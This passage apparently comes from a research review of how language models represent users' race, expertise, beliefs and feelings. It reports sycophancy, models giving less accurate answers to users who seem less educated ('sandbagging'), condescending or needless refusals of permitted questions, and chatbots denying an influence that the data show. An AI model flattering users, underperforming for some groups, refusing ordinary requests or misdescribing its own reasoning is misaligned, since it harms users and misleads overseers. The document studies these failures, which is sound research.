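| Chatbot | No sign of race | Chatbot denied an influence | Chatbot acknowledged an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
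| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |

The denials were therefore wrong on average, at least about the effect of the race-linked cues. It is less certain that the chatbots inferred the user's race, because the topics users mentioned may explain the difference, as with the film recommendations.

Llama 3.1 70B recommended a narrow set of neighbourhoods to users who said they were Black, even though their requests differed in budget and preferences. Those neighbourhoods contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This suggests that the stated race outweighed the users' other details. However, Llama 3.1 70B also gave White users much less varied recommendations than the other chatbots did, so part of the narrowness is unrelated to race.

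### Different cues for the same group

If a model assigned users to a group and then applied its associations with that group, every cue to the group should shift its answers in the same direction, though some cues would shift them more. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six cues on seven models. Four cues gave the user's name or stated group, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were a previous conversation written by a real person and one written by a language model. The tasks included medical, legal and salary advice.

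Across all questions, the answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Much of this correlation comes from differences between the questions, so it is less reassuring than it seems. For example, a senior engineer should get a higher salary recommendation than a cashier whatever the cue.

The differences between groups were far less consistent. The researchers tested 24 combinations of task and attribute. Names in the system prompt produced significant group differences in one combination, real conversations in nine, and stating the group in the user's message in 20. Only two of the nine showed the same pattern with any other cue. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the users' age was stated outright. When models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, the difference between Black and White users in real conversations reversed when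 race was stated instead.

Weeber and colleagues, who measured only models' answers, suggest that models don't connect names and conversations to the representations they use for stated groups. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, trained on stated gender, also worked on first names. For gender, then, the connection seems to exist in the activations, and the models may just make little use of it. The differences after real conversations are also hard to attribute to a group, because each group had only five conversations and the researchers didn't control their topics.

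*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports a larger test of three models, including GPT-5.2, with 14.8 million prompts. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users did better. The researchers removed the effect of the questions by measuring how much each cue changed the answers compared with using no cue. These changes correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users under the same cue, but only 0.66 between different cues for the same race.

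The 0.98 partly reflects what the two versions of a cue have in common. For instance, a long previous conversation can change the answers in the same way regardless of who wrote it. Still, the comparison points to a third possibility besides lookup and individual modelling: models respond to the wording without assigning the user to any group. OLMo 2 is the best example. When asked, it never identified users as Black from messages in African American English, but the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models'.

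Other results in the same experiment fit better with the model applying stereotypes. GPT-5.2 recommended starting salaries about $1,240 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was White. The race the researchers intended to signal made a difference of only $238, which was not significant. However, the model made these guesses in response to a separate question, so it may not have made them while giving advice.

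### Telling two people apart

Evidence that a model learns about individuals has to show that it treats two people differently because of what each has revealed. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, found that a recommender could read written profiles of its users without learning their tastes. The recommender was a language model fine-tuned to predict how a person would rate a film, given a profile that another model had written from the person's reviews.

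The profiles formed neat clusters in the recommender's activations, but the clusters followed the wording of the profiles rather than people's tastes. When the researchers compared the clusters with the genre that each of 1,500 people had reviewed most, the match was about what chance would produce (the adjusted Rand index was 0.0008, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance). A linear probe for favourite genre was right 44.9% of the time, worse than always guessing romance (53.0%).

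Steering changed the probe's output but barely changed the recommendations. Moving the activations from romance towards crime raised the probe's probability for crime from 6% to 100%, but the average rank of crime films among 330 candidates moved by at most 0.2 places.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. The training data contained only films that people had chosen to watch and review, so the recommender could predict ratings fairly well with a simple sum:

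rating ≈ average + how generous the person is + how well liked the film is

No term in this sum reflects how well a film suits a particular person. When film descriptions were included, the match between profile and film explained only 16% of the variation in predicted ratings. Chat models have a different objective, so this result doesn't directly apply to them. But it shows that a model can use a profile heavily and still learn only one thing from it, in this case how generously the person rates films.

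*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) had more success with people's values. It turns a person's survey answers into a profile of 32 numbers, and a second network turns the profile into a steering vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers tested it on 848 people from the World Values Survey in the United States and Britain, using questions whose answers they had held back. Without steering, Llama placed everyone at the same point on the main dimension of values, which concerns religion and traditional morality. With steering, its placements correlated at 0.73 with people's actual positions.

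The profile comes from a separate network, so this shows that Llama can act on an individual profile but not that it builds one. In the same paper, the researchers also tried putting a person's roughly 130 survey answers in the prompt instead of using the profile. Llama predicted that person's held-back answers better than when the prompt contained someone else's answers, and the benefit was as large as with VISTA. Llama can therefore use detailed evidence about one person when the prompt contains it. In an ordinary chat, a model has to gather this evidence from passing remarks, unless it recognises the user from its training data.

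The profile may also be fairly coarse. VISTA can choose which survey questions to ask, and about eight of the 131 questions gave 94% of the improvement that came from using all of a person's answers. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from placing people on a few broad dimensions, such as how religious they are. The comparison with someone else's profile also can't rule out that the profile only describes the person's group, because the other person could differ in country, age and religion. A stricter test would swap profiles only between people who match on all three. Any accuracy lost would then have to come from what distinguishes the person within the group.

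## Does the model track what the user believes, wants and feels?

A user's beliefs, wishes and feelings can change with every message, unlike their age or gender. The person whose Python program failed with "list index out of range" may think Python numbers the items in a list from 1, when it starts from 0. To clear up the mistake, a chatbot has to take into account both how lists work and how this user thinks they work.

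Evidence that a model tracks states of mind therefore has to show that it connects each state with the right person. In the message "My sister is furious with me", the sister is the angry one, so a probe that outputs "angry" has only detected a feeling in the text. The mood probe in the forum experiment was the only one that didn't appear to follow the user, and Kim and colleagues' political probe followed each passage of an essay rather than its writer. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) reports a similar error. When people used words like "sadness" or "scared" in a story about their past, the AI tended to classify their current mood as negative, even if they finished the conversation feeling at ease.

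### Beliefs that differ from the facts

Zhu, Zhang and Wang used short stories in which a character may have a false belief (*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, 2024). In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and gave the text to Mistral-7B without asking a question. They then trained linear probes on each attention head's activations at the last token, some to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether Noor believed it.

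| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance on the character's belief, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Wording alone doesn't easily explain this. The last column depends on a combination of two clues, and a classifier that only adds clues can get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. The network must therefore have combined the clues before the probe read them. The best scores may be slightly inflated because they were picked from about a thousand heads.

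But the network could combine the clues without representing Noor. The words "does not see" might simply make the network reverse whatever it has computed about the statement's truth. A stricter test would also include questions about the coworker, who knows about the swap in both versions.

Zhu and colleagues next steered the most informative heads while the models answered questions about characters' beliefs. The most effective direction came from a probe that predicted both whether the character believes a statement and whether the statement is true. Steering along it pushed the activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false". The table shows how often the models answered correctly, and how often they were right about both versions of the same story.

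| Model | Steering | Character is right | Character is wrong | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | Joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Joint direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

An edit that merely made the models favour the outdated answer would raise accuracy when the character is wrong and lower it when the character is right. It would not help the models get both versions right, because the two versions have different answers. The edit may have done only this to DeepSeek. But Mistral's score for getting both versions right nearly doubled, so its answers came to depend more on what the character had seen. The same direction also raised Mistral's accuracy in predicting a mistaken character's actions from 30% to 40%.

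### Keeping two characters apart

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories with two characters, in which the right answer depends on whose belief the question is about. For example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If asked what Carla believes each container holds, the model should answer "coffee" for hers and "unknown" for Bob's.

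The researchers worked out how Llama-3-70B does this by copying activations between stories, using 80 cases that the model answered correctly. They found that the network internally labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and her container together with the label for the drink. When a question mentions Carla and her container, attention uses their labels to find the label "second drink", then uses that label to find the word "coffee".

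The best evidence comes from an experiment that replaced activations at the last token of the prompt with those from another story, in which the answer was the first drink, tea. When the researchers did this at layers after 56, the model output "tea", as expected if the copied activations contained the answer itself. At layers 34 to 52, it output "beer", which was the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer to both questions, so those layers must carry the label rather than the word.

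Copying in the activations for a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. The model had therefore connected the information about who could see what with the right character.

This mechanism could help a model keep a user's beliefs separate from those of other people. But the stories state exactly what each character did and saw, and the questions name the character. A chatbot has to infer from the Python user's error that the user believes lists start at 1, and neither experiment tests this kind of inference.

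### What the model assumes the user wants

Researchers have studied whether models track what users want mainly through sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models flatter users partly because they wrongly assume that users want reassurance. The data included personal advice questions and 2,000 posts by people who had behaved badly, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

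The researchers first asked models to describe the user's likely state of mind. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions for these kinds of messages. The models then scored each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, for example that the user wants emotional support, wants information or is right. The largest models' scores agreed moderately with people's ratings (AUC of about 0.72).

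Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the user's message. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variance in the scores for the 70B model and 50% for the 8B model. They explained 91% of the variance in the emotional support score for the 70B model.

It is less clear whose assumptions the probes detect. Some probes predicted scores that GPT-4o or Gemini had given, and the smaller Llama's activations predicted the larger Llama's scores better than the smaller one's. The researchers attribute the Llama result to the poor quality of the smaller model's scores. But the probes could also be detecting what the message suggests to any capable reader, regardless of what the model assumes.

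Steering is a better test of whether the assumptions affect the model's replies. The researchers added each probe's direction to the activations at nine strengths, from −4 to 4, and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy. Emotional validation rose steadily as they strengthened assumptions such as "wants emotional support", with rank correlations above 0.89 for nearly all the probes. Rank correlations don't measure how large the increase was. Strengthening "wants information" or "wants practical help" made the model less likely to accept a user's flawed premises, but the overall difference was small.

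Steering the model towards the assumption that the user wants objectivity had the opposite of the intended effect and made the replies vaguer, perhaps because the model gave fewer opinions. Steering had only a weak effect on whether models agreed with factual errors or corrected false beliefs about cancer. The researchers suggest that a model can't correct a user if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

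These directions reduced sycophancy about as much as directions trained on sycophancy itself, but did less damage to the replies. Quality scores given by a separate model fell by at most about 10%, compared with over 50% for the sycophancy directions. Cheng and colleagues think this suggests that the assumptions help cause sycophancy, though they warn that the directions may capture related features of language instead.

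### Are the assumptions wrong?

Cheng and colleagues also asked people what kind of support they would expect when asking an AI a question, and asked others what someone asking a person the same question was seeking. For messages written to hint at a wish for reassurance, 58% of those asked about an AI chose emotional support or encouragement, compared with 94% of those asked about a person. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 54% and 68%. The researchers suggest that models learned from human conversations to expect a wish for reassurance, and haven't adjusted to what people expect from AI.

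However, one group said what they would expect if they were asking, while the other judged what someone else wanted. People may want comfort from an AI without expecting to get it. When another task matched the questions more closely, people again expected more information and practical help from AI. But even for the AI, over half of the answers about the Reddit posts were emotional support or encouragement, so a model that assumes this will often be right.

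A model can assume that a user wants validation without flattering them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about why people use AI. The copies trained on articles about users who exploit others inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. They also revised this judgement less when shown the user's earlier requests. On 300 requests for advice, these copies were more likely to assume that the user wanted validation rather than objectivity, yet their replies were the least sycophantic. How a model responds to a perceived wish for validation seems to depend on what else it assumes about the user.

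The same paper shows that distrust can be specific to people. In a game, the model could send up to $10 to a partner, who might return some of it. Given a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned little, the distrustful models sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. When the researchers repeated this with another model, OLMo, the gap was smaller ($1.50 to a person and $3.50 to the device), and the copies trained to think well of users also sent more to the device than to a person.

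Agreeing with a user's factual mistakes may work differently from agreeing with their opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found that steering works better with separate vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy than with one combined vector. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in when a user pushes back. It also describes earlier research arguing that models represent the right answer but override it.

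*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes for this behaviour with classifiers given only the text. The probes had a 15.2% advantage on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but on Qwen models they did better only on the strongest cases. The Llama result suggests an internal change that the text doesn't show, but that change need not be an assumption about the user.

### Whose feelings does the model represent?

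Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations on the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors also responded to messages that implied an emotion without naming it.

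To find out whose emotion the vectors track, the researchers wrote eight user messages that called for a reply in a different tone from the message. In one, the user dismisses weeks of sharp chest pains. The vectors' readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional tone (0.87) better than those from the user's message did (0.59). The vectors therefore mostly track the emotion of whoever is speaking or about to speak.

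But emotion vectors don't always show the speaker's feelings. When a user said they felt great after taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" vector was more active than when the dose was 1,000 mg, even as the model read the user's own words. This activation reflects how alarming the situation is, so a dashboard that displayed it as the user's mood would be wrong.

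The researchers then generated conversations between a human and an AI, assigning each an emotion at random. They computed separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion. The vector for a sad human during the human's turn was very similar to the one for a sad AI during the AI's turn. Both were nearly at right angles to the vectors for sadness in the party who was not speaking. The pattern stayed the same when the parties were called "Person 1" and "Person 2".

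Claude Sonnet 4.5 thus represents the speaker's emotions separately from the other party's, but the researchers found no representation reserved for the user. While the assistant is replying, the model encodes the user's emotion as the other party's. When the researchers used these vectors to steer replies to "Hi, Claude," adding "the other party is angry" led to an apology, and adding "the other party is afraid" led to reassurance. These are single examples, and some other vectors produced nonsense, such as a welcome to a car dealership.

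The "other party" vectors may partly encode the speaker's reaction. The vector for an angry other party was closest to those for a speaker who feels sorry or guilty. Claude also wrote the conversations, so this similarity could reflect how it portrays people reacting to each other.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the model continuously encodes a person's mood. A probe trained to detect characters' hidden or unexpressed emotions was up to 83% accurate on test conversations, where chance is 7%, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The model may instead retrieve a person's emotion when it is relevant. In sentences about two people with different emotions, a word such as "her" that referred back to one of them reactivated that person's emotion in the model's later layers.

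The emotion vectors offer another explanation for sycophancy. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future, and Claude, when steered strongly enough towards "loving", called this a "profound gift". These vectors describe the tone of the assistant's reply, so a model could become more sycophantic without changing what it assumes about the user. Cheng and colleagues' steering may work partly by changing the tone in this way.

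### Predicting what the user will do next

A model that tracks a person's beliefs and wishes should be able to predict how that person will react. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message. Another model judged whether that message responded to the conversation, and its judgements agreed fairly well with people's.

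When the models always chose the most probable token, they rarely wrote a suitable follow-up. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths problems rose from about 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest, but the share of suitable follow-ups stayed near zero. The models often repeated the original question instead. Random sampling produced more suitable follow-ups. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share rose from 0% to 22% on maths problems and from 1.5% to 36% on hard science questions. Larger models were not consistently better at this.

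Some models did respond to an obvious problem with the answer. When the researchers cut off the end of the answers to maths problems, GLM-4.7's rate of suitable follow-ups, such as requests to finish the answer, rose from 1% to 55%, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at zero.

The models may represent the user despite their low scores. Chat training mainly rewards good assistant replies, so a model may use information about the user without being able to write as a user. The test also counts a new question as a failure, although someone who has just received a correct answer might well ask one.

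In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents the user's role. They gave 720 real conversations to Qwen 3.5 9B and had it reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the assistant reflections from the average for the user reflections to get a "user role vector". Because both reflections were about the same conversation, most of the effect of its topic should cancel out.

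Steering along this vector made the model write more like a user. The score for its requests rose from 1.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale that measures brevity, informality and how gradually a message gives information. Steering the opposite way lowered the score to about 1.

Steering hardly improved the model's predictions of what users would do. The researchers took 735 conversations in which the user gave up after the eighth exchange, and asked the model after each exchange whether the user would stop there. With steering, the model predicted an early exit in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it never identified the right exchange more than 5.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for choosing one of the eight at random.

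The vector seems to encode how users in general differ from assistants. When Jeong and colleagues had the model play particular maths students, steering made its messages more like real students' writing. But it also exaggerated the behaviour described in the students' profiles, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. They warn that steering may hide the differences between students.

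## Do people judged less expert get worse answers?

A chatbot that judges someone to be a beginner may give simpler answers, which can help. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short, jargon-free answers that explain basic concepts, while experts expect dense answers that start with the conclusion and skip the basics. In *ExPerT* (2026), participants were generally more satisfied with answers fitted to their expertise, whether they had stated it or a model had inferred it.

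But a model could also tell beginners less than they need, or give them more wrong answers. Suppose a user asks which number Python gives to the last item in a list of three, and the options are (A) 1, (B) 2 and (C) 3. The table shows some possible replies.

| Reply | Written for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "B. Zero-based, so length minus one." | Expert | Correct |
| "B. Python starts counting at 0, so it numbers the items 0, 1 and 2." | Novice | Correct |
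| "B." | Novice | Correct |
| "This is quite technical. Perhaps ask a teacher?" | Novice | Refused |
| "C. There are three items, so the last is number 3." | Novice | Wrong |

The score depends only on the chosen option, so length and difficulty don't affect it. It can't show whether a novice who got only "B" as an answer learned less than they needed to. Some participants in the Harvard group's user study noticed that their answers got shorter after they changed a setting, and the score also can't show whether people lose anything when that happens.

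Refusals can make accuracy misleading, because studies often count them as failures:

accuracy = correct / (correct + wrong + refused)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions for an expert and gets 90 right. For a novice, it gets 80 right and 9 wrong, and refuses 11. If refusals count as wrong, its accuracy is ten points lower for the novice, but when it answers, it is right about 90% of the time for both.

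### User biographies

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that language models gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated, an effect they called sandbagging. They placed a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that the models were not public and that the experiment had no baseline without a biography. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether one biography lowered accuracy or the other raised it.

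Poole-Dayan and colleagues added this baseline and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are now several generations old. They used 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset. One biography described Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'", and another described Alexei, who came from a Russian village and wrote in broken English. Others described scientists from Boston and Mumbai.

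These people differ in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with similar language and identical hobbies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these pairs.

| Model | Test | No biography | US, educated | Iran, educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
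| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, although its SciQ score fell 2 to 3 points with another set of biographies of less educated people. Llama's SciQ score fell sharply even for the educated American, but stayed at 89% to 91% with biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, so something other than education must have caused the drop.

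The clearest evidence comes from Claude. Its scores fell by 2 to 3 points when the American was less educated, but by 11 points on TruthfulQA and 25 on SciQ when the Iranian was. Other biographies of less educated Iranians and Chinese people also lowered Claude's SciQ score, to between 80% and 85%, so the result doesn't depend on a single biography.

Some of this drop came from refusals. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.8% from educated foreigners, 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% without a biography. If these averages applied to the Iranian in the table, refusals would explain only about 7 of the 25 points, but Claude may have refused that user more often. Claude refused some questions about nuclear power, weapons and anatomy from less educated foreigners while answering the same questions for others.

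When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to educated users. In several examples, however, Claude seems to have been speaking as the user. Asked about investing, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt was a first-person biography followed by a question, and Claude may have taken the biography as a role to play. In that case, Claude could give a wrong answer because it is imitating an uneducated user instead of responding to them.

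### Attempts to repeat the result

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, found no sandbagging. They tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, on 750 questions from five reasoning tests, putting "very educated" and "very uneducated" user biographies before the questions. Both biographies lowered accuracy by about 1% on average, and the models did 0.1% better for the uneducated user.

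The researchers checked every question by hand, but they didn't use TruthfulQA, so the effect might occur only on questions about common misconceptions. With only 750 questions, the study could also have missed a gap of up to about four points in any one model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a smaller gap than that between Claude's answers to educated and less educated Americans.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested expertise and reading level separately, using five sets of factual questions. They put a short description of the person asking before each question. For a question about a German biologist, the person could be described as a high-school student preparing a science project or as a historian who had written books on the field. A system prompt instructed the models to be objective and accurate. The table gives the average difference in accuracy across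 the five sets, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Low authority minus high | Basic reader minus advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.1 | −1.7 |

Students got about as many correct answers as specialists. Basic readers got somewhat fewer from two of the models, but many of these readers were described as young children, who would seldom ask about biomedical research. The asker's attitude could matter more than their expertise. On one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 32% to 15% for a person who believed everything and to 16% for a sceptic.

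Descriptions unrelated to the question also lowered accuracy. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 40% to 18%. The effect was smaller in the 2025 models Llama 4 Maverick (49% to 45%) and DeepSeek-R1 (45% to 42%). Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868, the model responded that it didn't know the answer, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person. For example, when a Colombian swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, the model responded that the question didn't seem related to the swimmer's background.

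The same problem could affect the comparison between Jimmy or Alexei and a scientist. A man who fishes and repairs cars is unlikely to ask about the amniotic egg, so a model may refuse because the question doesn't fit his description, without judging him unable to understand the answer.

Other information about a user can also reduce accuracy. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), simulated students, played by small language models, asked larger models about facts the students didn't know. Students taught by personalized models ended up 10.5% less accurate on average than those taught by standard models. The experiment did not isolate the effect of expertise.

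No study appears to have repeated the biography tests on the leading commercial models of 2026. MIT News reported the findings of Poole-Dayan and colleagues in February 2026, but those findings were about the models from 2024.

### Non-native English

Even when people don't mention their background, their writing may show that English is not their first language. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected over 12,000 prompts that 124 native and non-native speakers wrote for set tasks. On questions with an objective answer, accuracy differed between the two groups by about one percentage point at most. GPT-4o, for instance, was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. When it had to infer the star rating of a food review, it did better for non-native speakers (84% against 77%). Most of the participants had advanced English,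 so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with the language.

The researchers then told the models to respond as if they were talking to a native or a non-native speaker, and sometimes gave the wrong label. The table shows Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the objective questions.

| Who wrote the prompt | Label "native" | Label "non-native" |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 88% | 63% |
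| Non-native speaker | 87% | 63% |

The label changed the score by about 25 points, while the actual writer made almost no difference. But Sonnet answered some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, and the scoring counted answers as wrong if they broke the instructions or a program couldn't read them. Much of the drop may therefore come from answers in the wrong form. Haiku, a smaller Claude model, lost points because it explained several options instead of choosing one.

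Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how well 34 open models respond to requests in weaker English, using writing tasks such as editing and summarising. They had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at four levels of skill on each of five dimensions, from spelling to the development of ideas. Another model rated the responses out of five. Each step up on a dimension was associated with a rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, so going from the lowest level to the highest would add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

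The models didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but poorly organised requests with limited vocabulary tended to get responses with the same weaknesses. "Content", which covers how relevant and well developed the ideas are, was among the dimensions with the largest effects on response quality. A request with weak content may contain less information. The judge compared responses with a good translation of the original request, so a response could lose points for omitting details the model was never given. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55).

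### Dialect

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that several small models answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when the questions were written in a dialect of English. For questions a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in African American and Singaporean English was 5 to 16 points lower on a reading test and 7 to 20 points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

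These figures exaggerate the effect of dialect because they include only questions the model got right in the original wording. If some of those answers were lucky, the score would fall after rewording even if the new wording were no harder. Accuracy over all the questions also fell, but by less. The drop was largest for Singaporean English, which was also the hardest dialect for a language model to predict. This suggests that unfamiliar text causes at least part of the problem, whatever the model infers about the writer.

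*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) reports that all the models tested were more likely to give speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death in hypothetical cases. This is evidence that dialect affects how a model judges a person, but the models were making decisions about the speakers, not answering their questions.

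### Writing style in medical questions

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages without changing the medical facts and gave them to four models, including GPT-4. The table shows how often the models changed their advice on whether patients could manage at home, and how often they wrongly switched to recommending self-care. Both figures are in percentage points above the rate when the researchers resampled answers to the original message. The last column shows the change in diagnostic accuracy in a separate test using conversations.

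| Edit | Changed advice | Wrongly switched to self-care | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | −6.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | −9.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | −7.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | −8.0 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 | Not tested |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | −7.4 |

The switches to self-care could be dangerous, but they don't show that the models judged these patients less capable. The measure counts only changes towards less care, so a model whose advice merely became less stable would also score higher. Overall accuracy on the patients' messages did not change, which suggests that other changes offset these errors. In the conversations, swapping a patient's gender reduced accuracy about as much as adding typing errors, even though gender doesn't indicate skill. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the results as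 general brittleness rather than a consistent effect of any one edit.

Clinicians also respond to how patients write, but apparently less than models do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or writing style changed.

### Names

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the opening messages of real chats to OpenAI models with names typical of different genders and races. GPT-4o rated the quality of GPT-4o-mini's responses, and its ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of responses to randomly chosen messages. They were more common in open-ended tasks, and the rate exceeded 2% when users asked GPT-3.5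 for a story.

This is good evidence that a name alone has little effect on answer quality in ordinary chats. But names reveal little about expertise. The researchers acknowledge that changing only the name also leaves out differences in how groups write and what they ask about.

### Possible explanations

One explanation is that poorly written questions are more often followed by poor answers in pretraining data. A network that predicts text well would then continue at the same level, as Karvonen's chess networks seemed to do when a game began with random moves. Zhou and colleagues' finding that responses share the weaknesses of the request fits this explanation, and so do Claude's answers in the voice of a villager. However, Akpinar and colleagues found a model taking on the user's identity in only 35 of their 2,000 cases.

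Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest another cause. People who know little about a subject may give higher ratings to answers that confirm their mistakes, so training on ratings could teach a model to give such people less accurate answers. Researchers could test this by comparing accuracy for educated and less educated users before and after that training. Eloundou and colleagues made a similar comparison for users' names and found that biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning. Later training can therefore reduce differences in how a model treats users, but their study measured stereotypes rather than accuracy.

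Safety training could explain many of the refusals. A model trained to avoid misleading people may refuse to answer someone who seems unable to check the answer, and one trained to avoid helping with weapons may be more likely to refuse a user from Iran or Russia. This doesn't explain why a model would choose a wrong option instead of refusing.

The largest effects may also depend on artificial prompts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies contain stereotypes that may exaggerate the results. Akpinar and colleagues found that an unrelated description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on one test by 22% of its original value, but by only 0.3% when the model was instructed to be objective. The gaps were much smaller when Reusens and colleagues used prompts written by real non-native speakers and didn't tell the model that the writers were non-native.

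### Does the model's estimate of expertise cause the errors?

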